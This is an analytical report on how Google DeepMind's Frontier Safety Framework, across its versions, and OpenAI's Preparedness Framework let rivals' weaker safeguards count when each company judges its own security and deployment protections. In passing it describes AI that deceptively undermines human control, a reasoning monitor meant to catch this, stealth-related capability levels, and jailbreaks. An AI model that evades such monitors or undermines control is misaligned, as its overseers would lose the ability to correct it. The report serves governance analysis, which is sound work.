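# Google DeepMind's claim that some AI safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them

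## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and how it works

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of protocols Google uses to test its most capable AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, and to decide what protection a model with such abilities needs. In the current edition, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This bears on a question every developer of advanced AI faces, which is whether a company's safeguards may depend on what its rivals do. Judging Google's claim requires knowing which measures it means and who decides whether they are good enough.

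Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### Why companies publish such frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's public account of which abilities in an AI model it would consider dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve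 describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set out conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. Google DeepMind sets out both.

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that Google created the framework because advances in AI may eventually bring risks beyond those of present-day models. There is also a reason to make such plans public. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, pointed out in a report on AI security that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far outside its company, so policymakers need some way to discuss these plans with the firms that make them.

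Companies have also faced outside pressure to publish frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised two governments that they would do so, and California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them.

### From test to release

Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could help cause severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework has five CCLs. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development, the work of building better AI.

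| Critical Capability Level | What a model at this level does | Security level Google recommends |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
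| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Has helped to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

For the misuse levels (the first three rows), Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. A Google model that is dangerous enough therefore reaches the CCL even if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. Google takes rivals into account later, when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

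Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of the two levels covers CBRN weapons. The other covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google assesses how close it comes to each capability level. It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threats its staff have mapped. Testers aim to give the model the kind of supporting software and extra computing power that others are likely to add, because without them it can look weaker than it will be in use. For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether abilities have risen materially, and repeats the full assessment only if the rise could undermine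 its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk that would exist even if the model had reached a dangerous capability level.

The framework treats the two ML R&D levels differently by letting Google use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research. The argument is that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which applies the framework to an October 2026 model, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work were becoming automated.

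*Alert threshold.* Google does not assess its models continuously, so a model could pass a CCL between assessments. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model crosses it, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, but the alert does not by itself stop anything. The plan usually centres on mitigations, though it may consist of moving the alert threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable.

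*Reaching the CCL.* Once a model has the abilities that a CCL describes, Google can no longer accept the risk on the grounds that the model is too weak to do serious damage. It has to show that its protections are adequate. There are two kinds of protection.

Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft and tampering. One example is an internal interface that lets staff work with an unreleased model but makes its weights hard to copy. Deployment mitigations guard against harmful use or behaviour of a deployed model, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

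Refusal training restrains customers who reach the model through Google's service, but a thief who has the weights can remove that training and run the model privately, where Google can't monitor its use or cut off access. Running a stolen model is also cheap. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Google requires adequate deployment mitigations for the misuse levels only before release outside the company. For the ML R&D levels, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, such as letting a model automate AI research. Security matters even for a model that is never released, since someone can steal it.

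*Safety case.* Google then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. For a model at a CCL, it must also make a safety case, an argument that can be assessed and that shows why the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For a model at the CBRN level, Google might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests and that testers rarely managed to trick it, so real attackers are unlikely to succeed. Google can also consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and the abilities and safeguards of other companies' public models.

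Google may release a model externally only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. After release, Google may revise the safety case in response to incidents, and the same function reviews any material changes.

Google does not name this body. It describes its governance in a single paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework's text supports this criticism. Google commits to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate", and it "aims" to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but nobody outside the company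 has to approve a release. Google also gives no numerical threshold for "acceptable". It acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and it wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Any factor Google may weigh at this stage, including the conduct of rivals, is subject to its internal judgment.

### What the security levels mean

Google takes its security scale from RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed security specialists and AI company staff, catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

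Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who will not spend great effort on any one victim. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the world's leading state hacking groups, and level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states' few top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 out of reach.

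The requirements rise steeply at higher levels. Much of level 2 is ordinary good practice done thoroughly, such as encryption, guarded data centres and logs of who accessed the weights. For level 4, RAND proposed isolated storage for the weights and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. It expected this level to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower ones. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

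Google adopts the goals of these levels but does not bind itself to RAND's lists of concrete measures, which RAND did not intend as a compliance standard. The "2+" in the table is Google's addition. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND named them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Google adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a security team on call around the clock.

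Google openly weighs the downsides of stricter security when it decides which level to recommend. It acknowledges that a model at the cyber CCL might interest well-resourced states, which level 2+ is not designed to keep out. It still considers higher security probably unwarranted, because defenders could use AI too and stricter measures would slow innovation. Google recommends level 4 despite the expense only for a model that can automate AI research, and it adds that the whole field must adopt that level. A developer that adopted level 4 alone would bear expenses that its competitors avoided, so it has a commercial reason, besides any safety reason, to care what they do.

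### The Seoul commitments

Google made voluntary commitments on severe AI risks before it wrote anything about safeguards that depend on other companies adopting them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later.

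Google had published version 1.0 of its framework four days earlier. The companies committed to publishing theirs by the next summit, in Paris, and Google released version 2.0 the week before it, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It would proceed with a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the strongest sentence, in the fourth paragraph, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

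The pledge contains no exception for what rivals do, such as releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards, or for customers a company would lose by holding back.

The text lets each company define its own thresholds, so a company could take rivals' actions into account without an explicit exception. Signatories may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model operates or "other relevant risk factors". A company could decide to count only the risk that its model adds to existing risk. After a competitor's careless release, that added risk might be small, and the company could deploy a dangerous model while staying below its threshold. The text neither endorses nor rules out this approach.

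The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. AGORA's copy cites the evolving state of the science as the justification and does not mention competition.

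## What the framework has said about industry-wide adoption, version by version

Version 1.0 of Google's framework, like the Seoul pledge, contained no exception based on what rivals do. In version 2.0, less than nine months later, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In version 3.0, Google removed that sentence but began to count rivals' safeguards when judging whether its own were adequate. Version 3.1 keeps those comparisons.

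Google has written about other developers in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The *effectiveness claim* is the factual claim that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Its truth doesn't depend on what Google intends to do, and it doesn't commit the company to anything. A developer could believe that strong security achieves little while its rivals' models are unprotected, but still adopt it, perhaps to set a standard for others.

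Only version 2.0 included the *adoption condition*, Google's statement that it might not follow its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones.

Under a *peer-comparison test*, a developer considers the safeguards or capabilities of rival models when judging whether its own safeguards are good enough. Google's framework allows it to apply such a test to every new model. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, Google may accept safeguards that it would have found inadequate if its own model were the only one of its kind.

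| Passage | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness claim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption condition | No | Yes | No | No |
| Some mitigations are recommendations for the industry collectively | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recommended security levels have limited social utility unless the entire field applies them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
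| The whole field must take on level 4 security for automated AI research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against AI that undermines human control must cover all systems with critical capabilities | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google may adjust a recommended security level in light of similar models | No | Yes, for example if they have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Yes, for example if they have weaker security | Same as 3.0 |
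| Security can be adequate if it matches that of similar models | No | No | Yes | Yes, also for tracked levels |
| Rivals' public models count when Google judges its deployment safeguards against misuse | No | No | Yes | Yes, also for the CBRN tracked level |
| Rivals' models count when Google judges its deployment safeguards for AI research abilities | No | No | No | No |
| Google mentions putting development or deployment on hold | It "would" do so or add other protocols | It "may" do so | No | No |

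### Version 1.0: no mention of what others adopt

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* does not claim that any safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them. It also does not make Google's safeguards conditional on other developers adopting them, or include a test that compares Google with its peers. Google described its lowest tier of security as industry-standard controls, and for one tier of deployment safeguards it proposed "the full suite of prevailing industry safeguards" where appropriate. That tier would be weak if safeguards across the industry were weak, but Google did not present weak safeguards at other companies as a reason to accept less protection for its own models.

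Google also made a promise that did not depend on anyone else. If a model reached the warning threshold before suitable mitigations were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL was deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations.

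Version 1.0 had five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, but Google had not yet decided which of them to apply to each critical capability level (CCL). Version 2.0 recommended a security level for every misuse CCL and added the language about other developers. Google did not connect the two changes, but a connection is plausible because a company has more reason to consider what its competitors will do once it has put a specific, costly measure in writing.

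### Version 2.0: a claim and a condition in one sentence

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" in its overview. In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. The framework adds that certain mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that readers should understand them as "recommendations for the industry collectively".

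The same sentence then states that Google's adoption of these mitigations would reduce risk effectively for society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The framework next states that Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Google supported the condition with a claim about "certain mitigations", but the condition applies to the framework's protocols in general. Those include testing models for dangerous abilities, reviewing safety cases and informing governments of unmitigated dangers. Google gave no reason why these would lose their value if other companies neglected them. A company that tests its own model learns what the model can do, whether or not its rivals test theirs.

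The sentence was also vague. Google did not say which organisations were relevant, how many of them had to act or how similar their protocols had to be. It also did not say whether it would delay a measure, weaken it or abandon the framework if they did not act. The wording "may depend", which is weaker than "depends", left Google free to make such changes but did not announce any.

Google has stated the effectiveness claim in two forms, and the weaker one is much easier to defend. In the weaker form, the social value of some mitigations is "significantly reduced" without broad adoption, which implies that some value remains. The stronger form is that they work only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Taken literally, that means one careless developer can make everybody else's efforts ineffective.

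#### Security levels for the whole field

The section on security repeats the claim in both its stronger and weaker forms. Google believes its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and that they will be "of limited social utility if not". The remark covers all the recommendations, so it applies to level 2 security for a model that helps with biological weapons as well as to the costlier levels.

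Each recommended level is Google's view of the minimum that frontier developers in general should apply to a model at that CCL. Google said its own security might commonly exceed this minimum, but it did not promise that its models would always meet it. Google was firmer about deployment safeguards, writing that its process for developing and reviewing them "will be applied" to models that reach a CCL.

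Google was most emphatic about level 4, which it recommended for a model able to automate the whole AI research process at a competitive cost. It wrote that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google reasoned that anyone who obtained such a model and had enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, with potentially catastrophic results if no effective defence existed. A thief could do this with weights stolen from any developer, so perfect security at one company would not remove the danger. Google did not say what it would do if the rest of the field refused to adopt level 4, although the adoption condition would have allowed it to refuse as well.

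#### Safeguards against deceptive AI

Version 2.0 has a section on the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, which it calls "deceptive alignment". Google proposed an automated monitor that would check a model's written reasoning for signs of this. It wrote that mitigating the risk effectively requires safeguards on all AI systems that reach critical capabilities, and presented its method as one possible approach for the industry.

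This remark resembles the claim about security, but the logic is somewhat different. A thief who finds Google's weights well protected can turn to a rival's, so Google's security may only redirect the theft. A monitor on Google's model makes that model less likely to escape control without shifting the danger to anyone else's. Because it cannot watch other companies' models, removing the overall risk requires monitoring all companies' models, but a single company's monitor is still useful without that.

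#### An early comparison with other models

Google also said it could adjust its recommended security levels if its "empirical understanding of the risks" changed. One example it gave was a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of other widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

This example already involves a comparison with other developers' models, but the comparison is about harm. If people have widely used equally capable models without severe harm, the capability may be less dangerous than Google feared. The example does not consider how well other developers protected their models.

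#### The announcement

In the accompanying blog post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called security "a collective-action problem", a situation in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each has reason not to contribute alone. It said that any single developer's security measures lose much of their social value unless the field applies them broadly. Because strong security takes time to build, the company urged all frontier developers to work on it together and speed up efforts towards common industry standards.

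The post applies the argument only to security, whereas the framework's overview refers to mitigations without specifying which. The post also conveys that Google wanted every developer to act, but omits that Google might decline to act if they didn't.

### Version 3.0: the condition goes and the tests arrive

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) drops the adoption condition and the phrase about recommendations for the industry collectively. Google now writes that the mitigations in question are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", and it repeats the effectiveness claim almost word for word.

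Most of the other language about the field survived. Google still describes its security levels as the minimum the field should apply, considers them of limited social utility if the field doesn't apply them, and insists that the whole field adopt level 4. AI research abilities now have their own section, but a footnote there carries over the caveats about security levels from the section on misuse. When Google rewrote the section on deceptive AI as an illustrative sketch, it dropped the remark that safeguards against deceptive AI must cover all systems.

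Google removed the condition but still reserved the right to change its approach as it gained experience. To do so, it publishes a new version, which outsiders can compare with the old one. Under the adoption condition, it could have declined to follow the existing version without revising it, citing the condition as permission.

Google did not explain the deletion when it announced the new edition. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described a new CCL for harmful manipulation, wider protocols for models that speed up AI research, and a more detailed risk assessment with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". They did not mention that rivals' safeguards could now affect those determinations.

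#### Matching the security of similar models

Version 3.0 replaced the earlier passages about pausing work with a summary of Google's criteria for accepting risk. A model that meets these criteria, which include the peer-comparison tests, may proceed to further development or deployment.

Google can satisfy the security criterion for a model at a misuse or AI research CCL in several ways. It can protect the weights to the recommended level. It can "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example if its measures "match or exceed" those that protect comparable models. It can also decide that releasing the weights openly would do more good than harm.

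Suppose Google trains a model that can automate AI research, for which it recommends security level 4, and two rivals protect comparable models at level 3. If Google also uses level 3, it falls short of its own recommendation but matches its peers, so it may judge its security adequate. If the rivals had used only level 2, Google would have needed only level 2 to match them.

The rule has no minimum. Google does not say whether it would compare itself with the best-protected rival, the worst or the average, or how it would find out how well other companies guard their weights. It also does not promise to tell the public when it relies on such a comparison. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases, published five months earlier, at least states its conditions.

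For level 4 security, the matching rule can lead to the same result as the deleted adoption condition, because Google does not have to adopt that level if the rest of the field does not. But the matching rule affects only how strong Google's security has to be, while the adoption condition covered all of Google's protocols, including its testing and its reporting to governments.

Version 3.0 made the security language firmer in one respect. Version 2.0 recommended security levels to the field but did not make them a criterion for Google's own models. Under version 3.0, reaching the recommended level became one stated way for a Google model's security to count as adequate. If Google falls short of that level, it needs another basis for calling the security adequate.

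#### From harmless rivals to poorly protected ones

Google also rewrote its example of when it might adjust a recommended level. It now gives the case where similar public models "have weaker security applied", and reasons that stricter protection of its own model would then add little.

The examples in versions 2.0 and 3.0 can lead to opposite results. A Google model might reach the cyber CCL when a rival's public model is equally capable, poorly secured and already implicated in severe attacks. The version 2.0 example would not apply, because the rival's model has demonstrably contributed to severe harm, but the version 3.0 example would, because the rival's model is easier to steal. Under version 3.0, Google could therefore lower its recommended security even though it had learned that the capability was as dangerous as it had feared.

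The argument about where extra security helps is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. The examples in both editions of the framework are only illustrations, so neither edition specifies exactly when Google may make an adjustment.

#### Judging misuse safeguards against public models

For deployment safeguards, version 2.0 listed factors for Google's staff to consider, such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse, but did not mention rivals. Version 3.0 added the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models to the list. Google reasoned that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the "marginal risk" of its own release, meaning the risk it adds to what other models already pose, is probably low.

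The full description of the process gives an example in which another company's public model has reached the same CCL and has mitigations that are less effective at preventing misuse than Google's. Releasing Google's model is then less likely to raise the risk materially, because a person seeking help with an attack already has an easier option. In this example Google has to do better than the other company, whereas for security it only has to match it.

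The comparison with rivals also matters less for misuse than for security. Matching a rival's security can by itself be a reason to call Google's security adequate. For misuse, the comparison is one of several factors, including how well Google's mitigations work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. A rival's weak safeguards only make it easier for Google to argue that the remaining misuse risk is acceptable.

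#### No such test for AI research abilities

For models that reach an AI research CCL, Google judges deployment safeguards by considering how well they work, the scale of the deployment, the likelihood of misuse or misalignment, and how the model tends to behave. The list of factors does not include rivals' models.

Google says only that different kinds of deployment can lead to severe harm in this area. The omission makes sense if the danger arises inside the company. If a model that Google uses to automate its research began to work against its developers, a competitor's poor supervision of a similar model would add a second danger without reducing the one at Google.

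The exemption covers only deployment safeguards. Google may still judge the security of a model with AI research abilities by matching it to similar models. Because the factors are examples, their wording does not strictly forbid Google from considering rivals here too.

### Version 3.1: firmer criteria with a looser exception

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) repeats the effectiveness claim, changing only the spelling of "organisations". It also keeps the remark about limited social utility, the call for the whole field to take on level 4, and all the peer-comparison tests, but it does not restore the adoption condition.

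Version 3.1 seems to be the latest. It is the last on Google DeepMind's own list of versions, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* of October 2026 still assesses the model against both critical and tracked capability levels, a combination that Google introduced in version 3.1.

The most significant edit to the acceptance criteria is the removal of "for example". In version 3.0, a model at a CCL posed an acceptable risk "if, for example," it met the listed criteria, so Google could also have accepted the risk on grounds it had not listed. Google DeepMind now writes "if", which does not strictly mean "only if", but a reader can reasonably take the list as complete.

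Google has closed the list of criteria, but the security criterion remains open-ended. Google may still "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, and it has added a further example, "based on mitigations already in place". This could mean that existing measures suffice if they match those of similar models, or that they can suffice by themselves and matching is a separate ground. On the second reading, Google could call its current security adequate without reaching the recommended level or comparing itself with anyone. Both readings allow other grounds, since these are only examples.

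This affects the main security improvement in version 3.1, which raised the recommended security level for the three misuse CCLs from 2 to 2+. If rivals protect similar models at level 2, Google may still find level 2 adequate by comparison. The higher recommendation reflects a change in what Google thinks developers should do, but it does not guarantee that Google will require the same of itself.

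#### Comparisons below the critical levels

Google extended the tests to its new Tracked Capability Levels but recommends no specific security level for either of them. For models at these levels, Google alone assesses whether its security is adequate, and one of the few grounds it names is that its security matches that of similar models.

For deployment safeguards, Google kept the distinction it made in version 3.0. It considers rivals' public models at the tracked level for CBRN weapons, but does not list them as a factor at the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where it looks at its mitigations and the model's tendencies. The new glossary's definition of a safety case makes the same distinction, including other public models among the considerations for misuse but not for AI research and misalignment. This repetition suggests that the distinction is deliberate.

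#### Risk as an increase

Another rule concerns rivals less directly. In version 3.0, Google said it would consider deployment safeguards adequate once "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" had fallen to an acceptable level. In version 3.1, it specified that this means the increase from the proposed deployment.

The natural baseline for measuring an increase here is a world in which Google does not deploy the model but everything its rivals have already released is still available. If criminals can get nearly the same help from an existing model, the increase from Google's release may be small even when Google's safeguards are mediocre. The rule therefore implies a comparison with other public models even without the explicit wording.

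The same rule applies to models with AI research abilities, so marginal reasoning plays some part there, even though Google does not list rivals' models as a factor. It should matter less, because if Google's use of a model creates a new danger inside Google, that danger counts as an increase in risk no matter what other companies have released.

#### What the change log leaves out

Version 3.1 was the first edition with a change log. None of the log's six entries mentions the deletion of "for example", the new ground for finding security adequate or the extension of the peer-comparison tests. The closest entry says that Google included more detail on its risk management process, and Rijo classed it as editorial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis, does not discuss these edits either.

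## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta treat less careful rivals

Google lets other companies' weak safeguards count in favour of its own models, with few conditions. OpenAI allows itself something similar, but section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, "Marginal risk", sets out what it must do first. OpenAI published the document on 15 April 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework.

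OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards against severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

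A rival's release does not affect whether an OpenAI model has reached a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, it compares the model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. Google similarly measures misuse against a world without generative AI. At both companies, rivals matter only at the next step, when staff decide how much protection is enough.

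### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

Section 4.3 applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. The company could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

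- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI does not explain what rigorous confirmation involves. If a rival's model is public, OpenAI's staff could run the tests they use on their own models and see how easily they can get around the rival model's refusals. The word "develop" also covers unreleased models, although the change log in the same document mentions only a rival that "releases" a system. OpenAI would have to judge unreleased models from leaks or from what the rival chose to disclose, so the demand for rigour should rule out acting on most of them.

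An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition about overall risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and a rival's careless release raises it to 5%. If OpenAI then releases an equally capable model with full safeguards, the chance stays at 5%. With weaker safeguards, it rises to 5.2%, because most attackers already have the help they need. OpenAI might reasonably consider that increase too small to matter, although the same weak safeguards could have raised the chance from 1% to 5% if the rival had released nothing.

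This reasoning depends on the two models being close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use for an attack, some attackers who gained little from the rival's model will gain from OpenAI's. OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, and it makes the assessment itself.

OpenAI differs most clearly from Google in requiring itself to acknowledge the change publicly, whereas Google does not promise to tell anyone when it relies on a comparison. But OpenAI does not say whether it would announce the change before or after making it, whether it would name the rival, or whether it would describe the protection it had removed.

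OpenAI says the last condition is there to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". If safeguards came in five grades, with OpenAI at grade 4 and a careless rival at grade 1, OpenAI could drop to grade 2 but no further. Another careful company following the same rule could also drop to grade 2. Neither could end up below the careless rival, so the rule does prevent such a race. But it also lets the least careful frontier developer determine how far everyone else may fall, because OpenAI compares itself with the company that prompted the change, not with the industry's average or best.

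One company may have better refusal training while another checks its customers more thoroughly, and OpenAI does not say how it would decide which is more protective overall. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, that it was working with industry partners on a shared rating system for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. That would make one kind of safeguard easier to compare.

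#### How far the permission reaches

OpenAI can relax its safeguards only in the area where the rival has been careless. If a competitor releases a poorly protected hacking model, OpenAI can't relax its safeguards against biological weapons in response. Within the affected area, "safeguards" probably includes security as well as protection against misuse, because OpenAI lists security controls among its safeguard guidelines for every High threshold.

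Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets OpenAI lower the level of safeguards it requires, also covers Critical systems. But the framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards and only commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified them. On a strict reading, OpenAI would therefore have to write the full standard before it could justify lowering it.

Fortune (2025) reported that under the new policy OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". This shows how far OpenAI had moved, but the actual rule differs from Fortune's description in two ways. Even after a rival's release, OpenAI must still have safeguards and be more protective than the rival. OpenAI can also release a Critical model before any rival does if it can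 show that its own safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It took this second route with Astra in September 2026.

#### A friendly critic's doubts

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 edition, welcomes section 4.3. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a careless rival, but thinks a public promise to do so, with evidence, is better than the alternative. The author also thinks the section could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are, because a company that is not allowed to fall short has more reason to hide it when it does.

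A more serious criticism in the commentary is that the standard section 4.3 would lower is already vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the author says gives almost no indication of how much assurance is enough. If the ordinary standard is that loose, OpenAI may never need its exception, because it could judge a weaker set of safeguards sufficient and would have no adjustment to announce.

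### The easier route in section 4.2

Under OpenAI's framework, rivals' models can also affect the ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, assesses this before a release. Under Section 4.2, the group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well its safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments".

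To estimate that baseline, the group reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not apply the conditions of section 4.3 here. The group does not have to rigorously confirm that a rival has been careless, and OpenAI does not have to announce that the comparison affected its decision or keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

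Under section 4.3 OpenAI changes the level of protection it requires, while under section 4.2 it applies the same requirement to a world that has become more dangerous. Both can lead OpenAI to release a model with less protection than it would otherwise have needed. For example, the group might normally ask for identity checks on users of a hacking model. If a similar model is already available without checks, the group could conclude that OpenAI's release adds little risk and that refusals and monitoring are enough on their own.

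OpenAI doesn't explain how the sections fit together. One could argue that section 4.3 should govern because it is more specific, so OpenAI must meet all of that section's conditions whenever a rival's carelessness leads it to accept weaker safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't state this, and a company in a hurry would have reason to prefer the less demanding reading.

Section 4.2 is subject to some weaker checks. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context, though it may summarize or redact them. If a rival's model was decisive, the published account should therefore mention it. OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and can report suspected violations. Outsiders will still have trouble telling from the published account whether the comparison was decisive or only one consideration.

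Under both sections, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. Company leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its participation. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is hardly independent review, but OpenAI at least specifies who is responsible, whereas Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

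### What has happened to OpenAI's clause since 2025

When OpenAI announced the 2025 edition, it said it expected to keep updating the framework. It has since published a second framework and announced a rewrite of the first, but neither appears to have removed section 4.3.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It has no counterpart to section 4.3, but that does not mean OpenAI repealed the clause, because the company uses the two frameworks together. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

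The newer framework may still limit OpenAI's use of the clause. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently minimize that risk, and it makes no exception for when a rival releases a model carelessly. The framework also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3, the model would still have to meet the newer framework's standard.

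It is uncertain how much that would restrain the company, since it again gives no number for "acceptable". Its risk assessments may also draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". Staff could use that information to argue that a release adds little to existing risk, much as they can under section 4.2. The newer framework has no equivalent of the stricter procedure in section 4.3, but it still allows this looser comparison.

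OpenAI would have to publish any material change to the newer framework within 30 days and give its reasons. It set no such deadline for changes to the Preparedness Framework.

#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

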